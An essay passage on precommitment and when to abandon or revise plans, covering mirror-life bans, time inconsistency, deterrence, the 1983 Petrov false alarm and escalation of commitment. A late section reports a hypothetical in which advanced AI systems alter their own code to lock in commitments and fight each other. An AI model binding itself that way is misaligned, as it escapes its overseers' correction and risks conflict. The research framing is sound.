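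A tighter condition might draw on the steps in their own argument. To cause the worst outcome, a mirror bacterium would have to find enough food, survive the immune system, escape its natural enemies and spread faster than people could stop it. Biologists can investigate some of these steps without making the organism, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules or studying how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness. If all four steps are necessary, strong evidence against any one of them would be strong evidence against the worst outcome. It would be weaker evidence against lesser harms, and the group warns that even a mirror bacterium with a narrow range of hosts could do irreversible damage.

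Some of the evidence may be unobtainable. In January 2025, the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a meeting of experts on mirror life. The Government Office for Science's published notes of the meeting, *Mirror life* (2025), state that people will not understand many of the risks unless mirror life exists. The experts did not know, for example, how far a mirror bacterium's difficulty interacting with its host would offset its ability to avoid the immune system. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* makes the same point about whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones. To that extent, the condition requires an observation that people could make only by breaking their promise not to create mirror life.

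Duhem's problem makes these conditions even harder to write. If immune cells reliably attacked mirror molecules in a dish, a cautious biologist could still reply that a living, dividing mirror bacterium might behave differently from its isolated parts, and nobody could refute her without making one.

A calculation like the one for the organism shows how strong evidence might have to be to count as "compelling". Suppose, for illustration, that a mirror bacterium would bring 1 unit of benefit if it were safe and do a million units of harm if it were not. Creating one would be worthwhile only if the odds of safety were better than a million to one. Someone who starts with a 1 per cent estimate of the chance of disaster would need evidence about 10,100 times as likely if mirror bacteria are safe as if they are dangerous. But if a study has a 1 per cent chance of giving a wrong all-clear when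 they are dangerous, its all-clear is at most 100 times as likely if they are safe. All-clears from two completely independent studies of that quality would together be at most 10,000 times as likely, which is still just short of the evidence needed.

With such numbers, the condition is close to a permanent ban. That may well be the right policy. Adamala and colleagues think people can make useful mirror molecules by other means, so a ban would prevent little useful work. But calling it a ban would be more honest than suggesting that a few reassuring experiments could end it.

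Since the article appeared, institutions have done more to support the ban than to define the conditions for lifting it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board advised in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The Straits Times reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. In June 2026, the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall assessed mirror life using three questions they had developed for dangerous research: whether it is necessary, whether experts review it and whether its risks can be reduced. Wain-Hobson's *More tedium to call out* quotes their conclusion that producing mirror organisms does not meet these criteria.

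The United States went furthest in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, but the policy does not specify any evidence that would lift the prohibition. The review instructions mention new risks and implementation problems, but not evidence that a risk was smaller than people thought. The funding ban also does not stop such work everywhere in the country, which the policy's notes acknowledge would need further legislation.

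The conditions for stopping research on the way to mirror life are much more precise. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. According to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery cells use to build proteins. The British notes suggest limiting the length of mirror DNA. Inspectors could check any of these limits before a mirror bacterium exists.

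The Straits Times finds no consensus among scientists on where to draw the line, and suggests increasing scrutiny step by step as research comes closer to a living cell. An early line gives more time to notice and stop somebody who crosses it, but blocks more useful work. Doctors already use etelcalcetide, a drug made almost entirely of reversed amino acids, for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations on where guardrails could go.

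Step-by-step scrutiny resembles the Thames plan, and it works only if each step can be observed. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, doubt that it will work because they expect few reliable warning signs, and they note that the first successful experiment could also be the point when containment becomes impossible. They therefore want prevention in place before any sign appears. Their argument is strong against a plan that tightens the rules only after someone makes a mirror bacterium. It is weaker against a plan that tightens them once someone makes a mirror ribosome, provided that laboratories report what they make, which a secret or privately funded laboratory might not do.

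### How conditions go wrong

A condition can fail even if everyone intends to follow it. The table gives an example of each common kind of faulty condition, with a possible repair.

| Fault | Faulty condition | Better condition |
|---|---|---|
| vague | Close the beach if the water gets bad. | Close it if a weekly sample contains more than 500 bacteria per 100 millilitres. |
| unobservable | Evacuate the valley the day before the glacial lake bursts. | Evacuate when the water is within two metres of the top of the natural dam. |
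| too late | End the island trial if the organism reaches the mainland. | End it if a trap on the island's shore catches one. |
| easily gamed | License the organism once it passes a safety test. | License it if it passes two of three tests by an outside laboratory that publishes every result. |

A precise condition for giving up a plan can be worse than a vague one if it measures the wrong thing. If a lifeguard closes a beach only when a bacteria count passes a limit, swimmers may fall ill from toxic algae that the test doesn't detect. Under a vaguer rule, the lifeguard would have noticed the green water instead of waiting for the laboratory. Where people can't measure the danger itself, they should record why they expect their chosen measure to change before the danger arrives, so that others can check the reasoning.

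The release example shows how much damage gaming can do. Suppose the company may run the greenhouse test up to five times and needs to pass only once. Each test has a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and their errors are independent. A dangerous organism then has a 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent, chance of passing. Waiting for the test is worth only about 2.9 units instead of 6.6, so the government would have done better to release the organism at the start. The company can do this without falsifying a result, and if it submits only the successful test, its report looks the same as that of a company that passed the first time. People have raised similar worries about AI developers' conditions for pausing their work, including who runs the tests and who sees them.

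Announcing a condition can also affect whether it is met. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy led Oedipus to kill his father. Suppose a regulator announces that she will close any bank that loses a tenth of its deposits in a month. When a bank has lost 8 per cent, its remaining customers will rush to withdraw their money before it closes, and their withdrawals will meet the condition. She could avoid this by using a measure that withdrawals don't affect, such as the quality of the bank's loans.

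### When nobody can say what a mistake would be

All these repairs depend on people agreeing about what they are trying to avoid. With some decisions, people know roughly what will happen but don't agree on how to judge whether it would be a mistake.

Suppose people could irreversibly remove the capacity for grief from themselves and all their descendants. Some would think this a great mercy and others a terrible loss, and no trial would settle the disagreement. If the first thousand people to try it reported that they were content, supporters would count that as success, while opponents would say that people who can no longer mourn anything would not mind losing grief. Both sides could accept every measurement and still disagree about when to stop. In Popper's terms, they have not agreed on any observation that would refute either view.

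They could try to put the condition on how they decide. For example, they might rule out the change until an assembly has debated it for twenty years and supporters of several moral traditions have accepted it. Anyone can observe whether that has happened, but it would show only that people had come to agree, whether through better arguments, fatigue or skilful persuasion. They would need another standard to say which kinds of reflection count as progress, and they may disagree about that standard too. Leaving the question to wiser successors has the same problem, because somebody has to decide now what would make a successor wiser.

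If waiting does little harm, people may not need to settle any of this yet. They can set a date to return to the question and block the irreversible step until then. But some of them may be living with a grief that ruins their lives, and for them twenty years of debate is itself a serious and irreversible loss. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on the same standard that the two sides can't agree on.

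## How firmly should one be bound?

Rob Hall set a turnaround time on Everest and then climbed past it. A written condition is of little use if the leader can ignore it on the day, and there are two reasons to limit that freedom beforehand. First, temptation, fear, pride or pressure from competitors may impair the leader's judgement by then. Second, other people act today on what they expect the leader to do later, so the leader may gain by ruling out a choice even if that judgement will be sound.

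### Time inconsistency

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who picks the best plan for his future spending will follow it when he is free to reconsider, even if everything turns out as he expected. Usually he won't. Seen from date τ, a plan is worth the sum over all dates *t* of

λ(*t* − τ) × *u*(*t*),

where *u*(*t*) is his enjoyment at date *t* and λ is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. As τ moves forward, the weights move with it, and a different plan may come out best. Plans are sure to stay the same only if λ(*t*) = *k*^*t*, so that each further day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

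For example, a man has to clean his gutters. The job causes him 6 units of discomfort on the day he does it and brings 10 units of benefit the day after. He gives today full weight and every later day half weight. On Sunday, cleaning them on Monday looks worth −3 + 5 = 2. On Monday, cleaning them that day is worth −6 + 5 = −1, while cleaning them on Tuesday looks worth 2, so he puts it off. He can keep doing this indefinitely. If each day's delay instead reduced the weight by a tenth, the job would be worth 2.7 on Sunday and 3 on Monday, and he would do it.

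Strotz describes two ways of dealing with this. The man can precommit, either by blocking his later choice or by arranging a penalty for himself. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Or the man can plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan that he will actually carry out. He would then stop counting on clean gutters and move his boxes out of the damp corner.

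Strotz was puzzled that people don't precommit more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities, which also makes them willing to give something up to keep choices open. Someone who expects to learn something useful but also to be tempted has reason both to stay flexible and to bind themselves.

The same inconsistency can affect emergency plans. Shefrin (2025) notes that people may decide in advance which risks they would accept and then change their minds as events unfold.

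### Which Ulysses should the crew trust?

Strotz began his article with a quotation from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

In *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), Elster writes that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They may remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. A gambler could ask a casino to ban him, promise a friend 1,000 euros if he goes back, put his savings in an account that needs a month's notice, or block the casino's advertisements.

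Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to keep him bound or the one who begs to be released. Here the first is fairly clearly the one to trust, because he knew beforehand that the Sirens' song would affect the judgement of anybody who heard it, and that the effect would stop once the ship had passed. But the crew had wax in their ears, so if he had seen a reef ahead and shouted a warning, they would have taken it for more begging.

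Strotz suggests a rough answer for ordinary cases. He would trust a person to plan her saving for the rest of her life if the plan began a couple of years from now, because none of the dates would be near enough to tempt her. This makes sense when the later self is more tempted and no better informed, but it gives the earlier self too much authority if the later one has learned something important.

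Groups face a further difficulty because they mostly bind other people. *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), Elster's chapter on constitutions, quotes Spinoza's early comparison of constitutions to self-binding, which mentions Persian kings who could not repeal laws they had established. Ulysses was bound by his own order, but a constitution also binds people born after it was written.

### Discretion, a ban or an enforced condition

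In the release example, the government has held the organism back for the first period and now has a greenhouse test with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. By the second period, foreign companies are about to sell rival products. The minister is so worried about losing the market that he counts only 5 per cent of the possible loss, 7.5 units instead of 150.

After an alarm there is an even chance that the organism is dangerous. To the minister, releasing it looks worth

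0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 7.5 = 1.25,

so he releases it anyway. He also releases it if there is no alarm. The test therefore makes no difference to what he does, and leaving him discretion is worth −6, the value of releasing the organism without a test. A firm ban is worth 0. A condition that somebody enforces, under which he may release the organism only if the test raises no alarm, is worth 6.6.

The distortion has to be large to do this much damage. After an alarm, the minister releases the organism only if he counts less than a fifteenth of the loss. If he counts a tenth of it, he holds the organism back and discretion is worth the full 6.6, so enforcement would add nothing. If a scandal abroad instead leads him to count the loss at more than 5.4 times its actual size, he will refuse release even after a clear result, and discretion will be worth no more than a ban.

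Now suppose somebody invents a perfect recall method before the second period. A recalled organism brings neither benefit nor harm in that period. Releasing in every case is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The condition still stops harmless organisms that set off an alarm, so following it is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

| | No recall | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| discretion | −6 | 9 |
| firm ban | 0 | 0 |
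| enforced condition | 6.6 | 8.1 |

The condition does 0.9 units worse than discretion if the recall appears and 12.6 units better if it doesn't. With this minister, discretion is better than the condition only if the probability of a recall is above about 93 per cent. Discretion is better than the ban if that probability is above 40 per cent.

The government may not know whether its minister's judgement will fail. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a recall, discretion is better than the condition only if the probability that the minister will ignore the alarm is below about 0.8 per cent. The threshold is this low because the condition already works well and little is lost when events make it outdated, whereas a ban gives up every benefit the organism could have brought.

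Other surprises would be worse for the condition. Suppose the government discovers that the greenhouse was too cold for the organism to do any harm, so a clear result was no evidence of safety. If the condition requires a release after a clear result, the minister has to release an organism that has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, whereas if it only permits one, a careful minister can still hold back. But a permissive condition gives no protection against a minister who is too frightened to release anything. Since the government can end a wrongful delay but can't undo a wrongful release, the permissive version is usually safer when the test is in doubt.

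### Limits with some freedom inside them

Economists have worked out how much freedom to leave in a related case. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a person who divides her money between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *k*. Beforehand, she thinks the right choice is the one that maximises

θU(*c*) + W(*k*),

where U and W measure how much she values each amount and θ is how badly she needs money now. Only she will learn θ, and only when the time comes. By then temptation makes her maximise θU(*c*) + βW(*k*) instead, where β is less than 1. A smaller β means a stronger temptation.

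If outsiders could verify her need, she could sign a contract that fixed her savings for each level of need, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. In the release example, outsiders can verify an alarm, so the government can write it into the condition. The conflict remains when the relevant information is visible only to the later decision-maker.

Amador and colleagues find that the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings. For a wide range of assumptions about how a person's needs vary, the best rule is that minimum with free choice above it. A tempted person with need θ spends as much as her earlier self would have approved for a need of θ/β. If her need is high enough, θ/β is greater than any need she could really have, so nothing she might know could justify what she wants to spend. The savings minimum can cap her spending there without losing any useful information.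 The best cap is a little stricter, because just below that point the benefit of restraint still exceeds the loss of flexibility.

In a worked example, her needs are spread evenly between half and one and a half times the normal level, and she values money logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same to her. She has 100 units and earns no interest.

| β | Minimum savings | How often she would like to save less |
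|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44 | 50% of the time |
| 0.6 | 48 | 86% of the time |
| below 0.5 | 50 | always |

When temptation is mild, the rule leaves her a good deal of choice. As temptation grows, the minimum she must save rises, and below a β of 0.5 she does best to fix her savings in advance.

Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, correct two of the original paper's results. They show that the best rule may involve "money-burning", or allowing someone an option only at a cost that benefits nobody. This can happen even when there are only two possible levels of need, and the cost can fall on the person whose need is greatest. A fine for crossing a limit may therefore sometimes be better than an absolute limit. That is reasonable for savings, but a fine is a poor way to regulate an irreversible release, because a minister who gives too little weight to the catastrophe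 may willingly pay it.

The approach also applies to governments that spend too readily. Halac and Yared use a similar model for fiscal rules, with persistent economic shocks, and point out that no fiscal constitution can list every contingency. For the organism, the corresponding rule would forbid a release after an alarm and otherwise leave the decision to the minister. He could then hold back because of doubts he can't prove, such as a suspicion that the laboratory was careless.

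### When to reopen a settled question

Most people have nobody to enforce their plans, so they have to decide for themselves when to reconsider them. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of this in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Intentions are useful to people with limited time because they settle a question and let other plans depend on the answer. Someone who keeps reconsidering where to go on holiday, for example, can't settle on a hotel.

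Bratman therefore assesses habits of reconsidering as well as individual occasions. A habit of leaving a question closed can be reasonable if it serves a person well over time, even if on one occasion she would have done better to reopen it. The stakes affect which habit is best. Suppose the effort of reconsidering is equivalent to 1 unit of harm, and reconsidering has a 5 per cent chance of catching a mistake. If the mistake would do 10 units of harm, the expected gain is only 0.5, so she should leave the plan alone. If it would do 150 units, the expected gain is 7.5, so she should reconsider.

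But this calculation assumes that thinking again will improve her judgement. The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), discusses cases in which it won't. Temptation often changes what people believe as well as what they want. A smoker who has given up may come to think that one cigarette would do no harm, and that belief will affect her judgement if she reconsiders. Holton thinks it can be rational for her to keep to her resolution by refusing to reconsider it, even though she would abandon it if she reconsidered.

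On Holton's view, a person should keep a resolution despite the desires she made it to overcome, but reopen it if circumstances turn out to be importantly different from what she expected. A climber who set a turnaround time to resist the feeling that the summit is very close shouldn't reconsider when she has that feeling at 12.45. If she hears by radio of an avalanche on the route down, she has a good reason to think again. Likewise, if the government wrote the release condition with competition in mind, the minister shouldn't reopen the decision because competitors are catching up. The invention of a recall would justify reopening it.

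The weakness of this advice is that a tempted person is good at finding important differences. She can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which differences would count as important, or by having someone else check.

Holton's smoker relies on willpower, whereas Ulysses relies on ropes. *Ulysses' will* classifies the use of such outside constraints as self-control but not as willpower. Willpower leaves a person free to respond to a reef or an avalanche. Ropes remove that freedom, but they work even when willpower fails.

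Edward McClennen makes the stronger claim in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a person can rationally carry out a plan because she adopted it, even if she would now choose differently without it. He calls this resolute choice. In the gutter example, the resolute man does the job on Monday because he decided on Sunday to do it. He gets the 2 units he wanted on Sunday, without paying for a device to force him. McClennen argues that people who can choose this way do better by their own standards than people who must either bind themselves or give up the plan.

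Critics answer that being that kind of person may well be an advantage, but that this doesn't give the man a reason to climb the ladder on Monday, when he still prefers to stay indoors. McClennen is more convincing than his critics when the man still accepts the aim behind his plan and expects to be glad afterwards. His argument is weaker in the government's case, because the second minister may never have accepted the first minister's plan.

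### Binding oneself when judgement is sound

Kydland and Prescott (1977) show in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government's plans can be inconsistent over time even if it always judges well.

In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, the best policy is to build dams and levees to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses. The government responds sensibly at each stage, but it ends up with houses in the wrong place and has to pay for flood defences, which a law against building there would have prevented.

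They also apply the argument to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls when prices rise faster than people expected. To put in some numbers, let

unemployment = 6 + ½ × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

all in per cent, and let the government consider inflation of *x* per cent as bad as *x*²/8 points of unemployment. Once people have formed their expectations, a little extra inflation is worthwhile until it reaches 2 per cent, whatever they expected. People can work this out, so they expect 2 per cent. Unemployment stays at 6, and the country has 2 per cent inflation for nothing. If the government could tie its hands, it would have no inflation and the same unemployment.

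Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when a policymaker correctly considers the whole future. By the time he chooses, people have already acted on their expectations, so he has no reason to consider how his choice would have affected those expectations. A wiser policymaker would face the same problem, so the government needs a rule that policymakers can't easily change.

A strict rule can also harm people who did nothing reckless. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes a hypothetical case in which a river that seldom floods sweeps away people's homes. Under a rule of no bailouts, these people get no help. A more careful rule might pay only for houses outside the mapped flood plain. It would still discourage people from building on the flood plain, provided they believed that the government would refuse to help families who lived there.

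In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a person can gain bargaining power by giving up some of his own choices. In one of his examples, a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. If the seller knows this and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, she has to accept that price.

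The commitment works only if the seller finds out about it in time and hasn't made one of her own. If she has already bet that she won't sell below 18,000, she and the buyer can't make a deal, although both would have gained from one.

### Threats and the toxin puzzle

A threat can be useful even though nobody would want to carry it out. Suppose a country faces a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would cause it a loss of 100 units. If it threatens to retaliate, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but retaliating would add another 300 to its loss. Without the threat, its expected loss is 10. If it makes the threat and would carry it out, the expected loss is 0.01 × 400 = 4, so the threat is worth making. But if an attack comes anyway, retaliating raises the loss from 100 to 400 without preventing anything.

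In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka considered cases in which only a sincere threat of terrible retaliation will prevent a terrible attack. It may then be right to intend to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. A good and rational person may be unable to form that intention, because she knows she would have no reason to act on it, and she might have to make herself a worse person to do what is right.

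Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a problem with the same structure that doesn't involve war. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account by morning, and she may then decide not to drink. But she knows that tomorrow she will have no reason to drink, and it is hard to see how she can intend to do something she expects to have no reason to do. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would be useful.

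The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) he argued that if adopting a plan is the best thing a person can do, carrying it out is also rational, even the unpleasant part. In the numerical example, a policy of threatening and retaliating reduces the expected loss from 10 to 4. On Gauthier's view, a country that retaliates has been unlucky but is still following the best policy available to it.

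David Lewis and Derek Parfit, among others, objected to this because it can be rational to make oneself into someone who will act irrationally, without that making the later act rational. Parfit imagines a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily mad, so that a robber's threats will no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. The criticism is convincing for the country in the example, where the retaliation itself gains nothing.

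Gauthier later gave up part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he held that a person should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made it. A farmer whose neighbour has helped with his harvest should keep his promise to help in return, because he still benefits from the exchange as a whole. A country whose threat has failed should not retaliate. This position is more humane, but an enemy who knows a country holds it has less reason to fear its threats.

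### The false alarm of September 1983

So far we have assumed that the country retaliates only after a real attack. If it promises to respond automatically to a warning, it may also respond to a false one. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm over the same period, and acting on it would also lead to a loss of 400. That adds 8 to the expected loss of 4, making a total of 12, which is worse than the 10 the country would face if it made no threat.

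An officer who can overrule the warning system changes the result. If he catches nine in ten false alarms, the expected loss from false alarms is only 0.8. A rival might expect him to hesitate and so become twice as likely to attack, which would raise the expected loss from real attacks to 8, but the total would still be only 8.8.

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later said that he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.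 Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the satellites' sensors.

Nobody knows how close the incident came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for the radar. But a rule of retaliating whenever the satellites reported a launch would have ended in catastrophe. Petrov judged the alarm false partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, a consideration the system did not include. Another officer might have judged differently, so the case supports leaving room for correction more than it supports relying on one man's good sense.

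A country can also give itself more time to decide whether to retaliate without weakening its threat. Schelling favoured weapons that would survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines. If an enemy can't destroy them, the country doesn't have to respond before the incoming warheads land, so it has time to find out whether a reported attack is real.

### Commitment races

Schelling's buyer gains by committing before the seller does. If both sides know this, each has a reason to commit as early as possible. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo uses the game of Chicken to describe the danger. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

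Suppose a driver gets 0 if the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves while he keeps going, and −10 if they crash. She expects him to commit to keep going soon. If she waits, she will have to swerve and get −1. If she commits first, she gets 0 unless he also commits before learning that she has, in which case they crash. She should therefore commit whenever the chance of that crash is below 10 per cent. At 9 per cent, committing gives her −0.9 on average, whereas tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver −0.5 on average and avoid a crash.

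Kokotajlo points out that committing "first" means committing before learning of the other side's commitment, regardless of clock time. A person who investigates her rival may discover a commitment she has to give in to, so she has a reason to commit while she still knows little. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the rival can respond to how she decides. The two sides would do better if both learned more before committing, but each gains by going first.

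His main worry is about advanced AI systems, which might bind themselves by altering their own code. He imagines two such systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and when they meet years later their commitments force them into a war. He answers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by saying that reputation may restrain AI systems less and that they could make more devastating commitments. He isn't certain the problem is a big one.

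How serious the problem is depends on how easily the parties can make commitments that are both visible and final. People can seldom make a commitment either visible or final. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to carry out the threat. Treaties, automated weapons and public promises come closer to this kind of commitment.

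One answer is to become known as someone who never gives in to exploitative commitments, so that nobody gains by making them. DiGiovanni replies, in a discussion of his own work on the problem, that a rival may have committed when he expected the other person to give in. The two may also disagree about what counts as exploitation.

### Commitments that stay open to new considerations

If the danger comes from committing in ignorance, people might make commitments they can revise when they learn of something they had overlooked. Macé, Clifton and Kollin explore a version of this in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). An "updateless" agent keeps to the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, which makes it hard to intimidate. A closed-minded one keeps to that plan even after discovering that it had overlooked an important possibility. An open-minded one asks which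 plan it should have chosen at the start if it had thought of that possibility, and follows that plan instead.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict what she will do. She plans never to swerve, so that he will. Then he keeps coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are reckless and never swerve. Suppose she decides that she should have given this a probability of 0.2 at the start. With the payoffs above, never swerving is worth 0.2 × −10 = −2 and swerving is worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves. If the probability had been below 0.1, she would have kept going.

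An ordinary driver who knows this can exploit Alice by continuing to drive so that she thinks of reckless drivers and gives way. Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always choose the best plan according to its revised view and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They favor choosing the best plan. Alice loses an average of 0.8 to ordinary drivers by being open-minded, but she saves 1.8 by not crashing into reckless ones. In a reply to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness*, they argue that she gives up no expected value by revoking her commitment, because she is doing what she would have planned if she had been fully aware.

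This is a good answer for Alice, but it doesn't end the race. Her rival now has a reason to influence which possibilities she thinks of, for instance by behaving oddly on purpose. She would have to judge how likely recklessness was at the start without being swayed by the display, and there is no agreed method for this. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the usual theory of probability can handle new possibilities better than people think. Even so, the theory wouldn't give Alice the right starting probability that a driver is reckless.

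Other proposals are meant to limit the harm if commitments do clash. DiGiovanni wrote *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. The agenda describes two parties that each commit to demanding 60 per cent of something before either can check what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves both better off, whatever strategies they began with. For example, they might keep their original demands but agree in advance on a less harmful way to settle a clash.

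Suppose two companies each demand 60 of 100 units of water, and a lawsuit would leave each with 10. They could agree that if their demands clash, each will take 40, the amount it would have got by conceding. Each would then get 30 more than from a lawsuit, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of fairness.

However, a company now loses nothing by demanding too much. If one company demands 60, the other gets 40 whether it concedes or demands 60 too. Both may therefore start to demand more, and if each demands 80, each gets only 20. The agenda notes this risk, which is like that of an insured driver taking less care. It says that each party will join only if joining doesn't encourage the other to raise its demands, but how to state and guarantee that condition is still open.

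Other recent work has also run into difficulties. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe improvements that rely on promises the parties can verify afterwards. They find efficient ways to search for such improvements in some cases, but in others even deciding whether one exists is computationally hard. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about superintelligent AI (ASI), originally made the claim in its title. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim, saying only that the proposed method might stop a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster.

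These proposals are still mostly theory. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), participants at a February workshop stressed the need for more conceptual work and for tests of clearly bad behaviour in AI models. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines how such tests might work.

A simpler precaution would be a cooling-off period, in which a commitment becomes binding only some weeks after it is announced. Two parties that found their demands incompatible could then withdraw them in time. Each might still wait for the other to withdraw first, so they would also need a rule for what happens on the last day.

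## Who judges the conditions, and who may change them?

Suppose the owner of the old car, whose limit for a single repair bill is 800 euros, gets a bill for 820. She is fond of the car, so she raises her limit to 1,000 and pays. If she can do this every time, the limit hardly constrains her. But if garages have doubled their prices since she set the limit and she can never change it, she will have to scrap a sound car over a routine repair.

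She could also leave the limit unchanged and ask the garage to split the work into two bills of 410 euros. So how much a condition constrains her depends on both who judges whether she has met it and who may rewrite it.

### Staw's experiment

People seem to be worse at judging a failing project if they started it themselves. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking 240 business students to play a financial officer at an invented company. Half chose which of two divisions would get an extra 10 million dollars for research and development. The others read that an earlier officer had made the choice. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another 20 million dollars between the two divisions. The table gives the average amount, in millions of dollars, that went to the originally chosen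 division.

| | Division had done badly | Division had done well |
|---|---|---|
| student made the first choice | 13.07 | 9.18 |
| someone else made it | 9.43 | 8.35 |

Students gave the most to a failing division they had chosen themselves. Students presumably believe in the division they pick, which could explain part of the difference. But those who had picked a successful division gave it only 0.83 million more than the others did, compared with 3.64 million more for a failing one. Staw's explanation was that people spend more to justify their first decision.

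Later results are mixed. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) found little sign of the effect in decisions about advertising and product design. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) pooled many studies and found that people responsible for the first decision do tend to persist more. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less into a losing project if they had set minimum targets beforehand or expected others to judge how they decided rather than the result.

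Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. The new managers may have judged the loans more honestly, but they could also blame the losses on their predecessors, so they may have written off too much.

### Rules for changing a condition

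An outside judge can take the decision away from the person who wants to escape the condition. The release example shows how good that judge has to be. Suppose the minister is the one who counts only 5 per cent of the possible loss, and there is again a one-in-ten chance that somebody invents a perfect recall before the second period.

| Who may waive the condition after an alarm | Expected value |
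|---|---|
| nobody | 6.75 |
| the minister | −4.5 |
| a judge who waives it only if there is a recall | 6.84 |
| a judge who also grants one bad request in a hundred | 6.73 |

A perfect judge improves on a fixed condition by only 0.09 units, so even rare mistakes cancel the gain. The power to change the condition is worth much more if the condition itself may be wrong. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-ten chance that engineers find the greenhouse too cold for any organism to set off an alarm. Every organism would then pass, and releasing them all would lose 6 units. Someone who could suspend the condition would prevent that loss, which is worth 0.6 units on average.

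The rules can therefore treat tightening and loosening differently. A government could let its chief scientist tighten the condition immediately, but require outside approval and a delay before anyone loosens it. A frightened official might tighten it for no good reason while people go on falling ill, so a tightening could lapse after six months unless the judge confirms it.

Requiring notice also reduces the temptation to change a condition on the day. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change to the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election to the House of Representatives. The notice has to last longer than the temptation. If the car owner's new limit takes effect after a week, she can leave the car at the garage for a week. But a long notice period can be dangerous if the condition turns out to be too weak, which is another reason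 to require notice only for loosening a condition.

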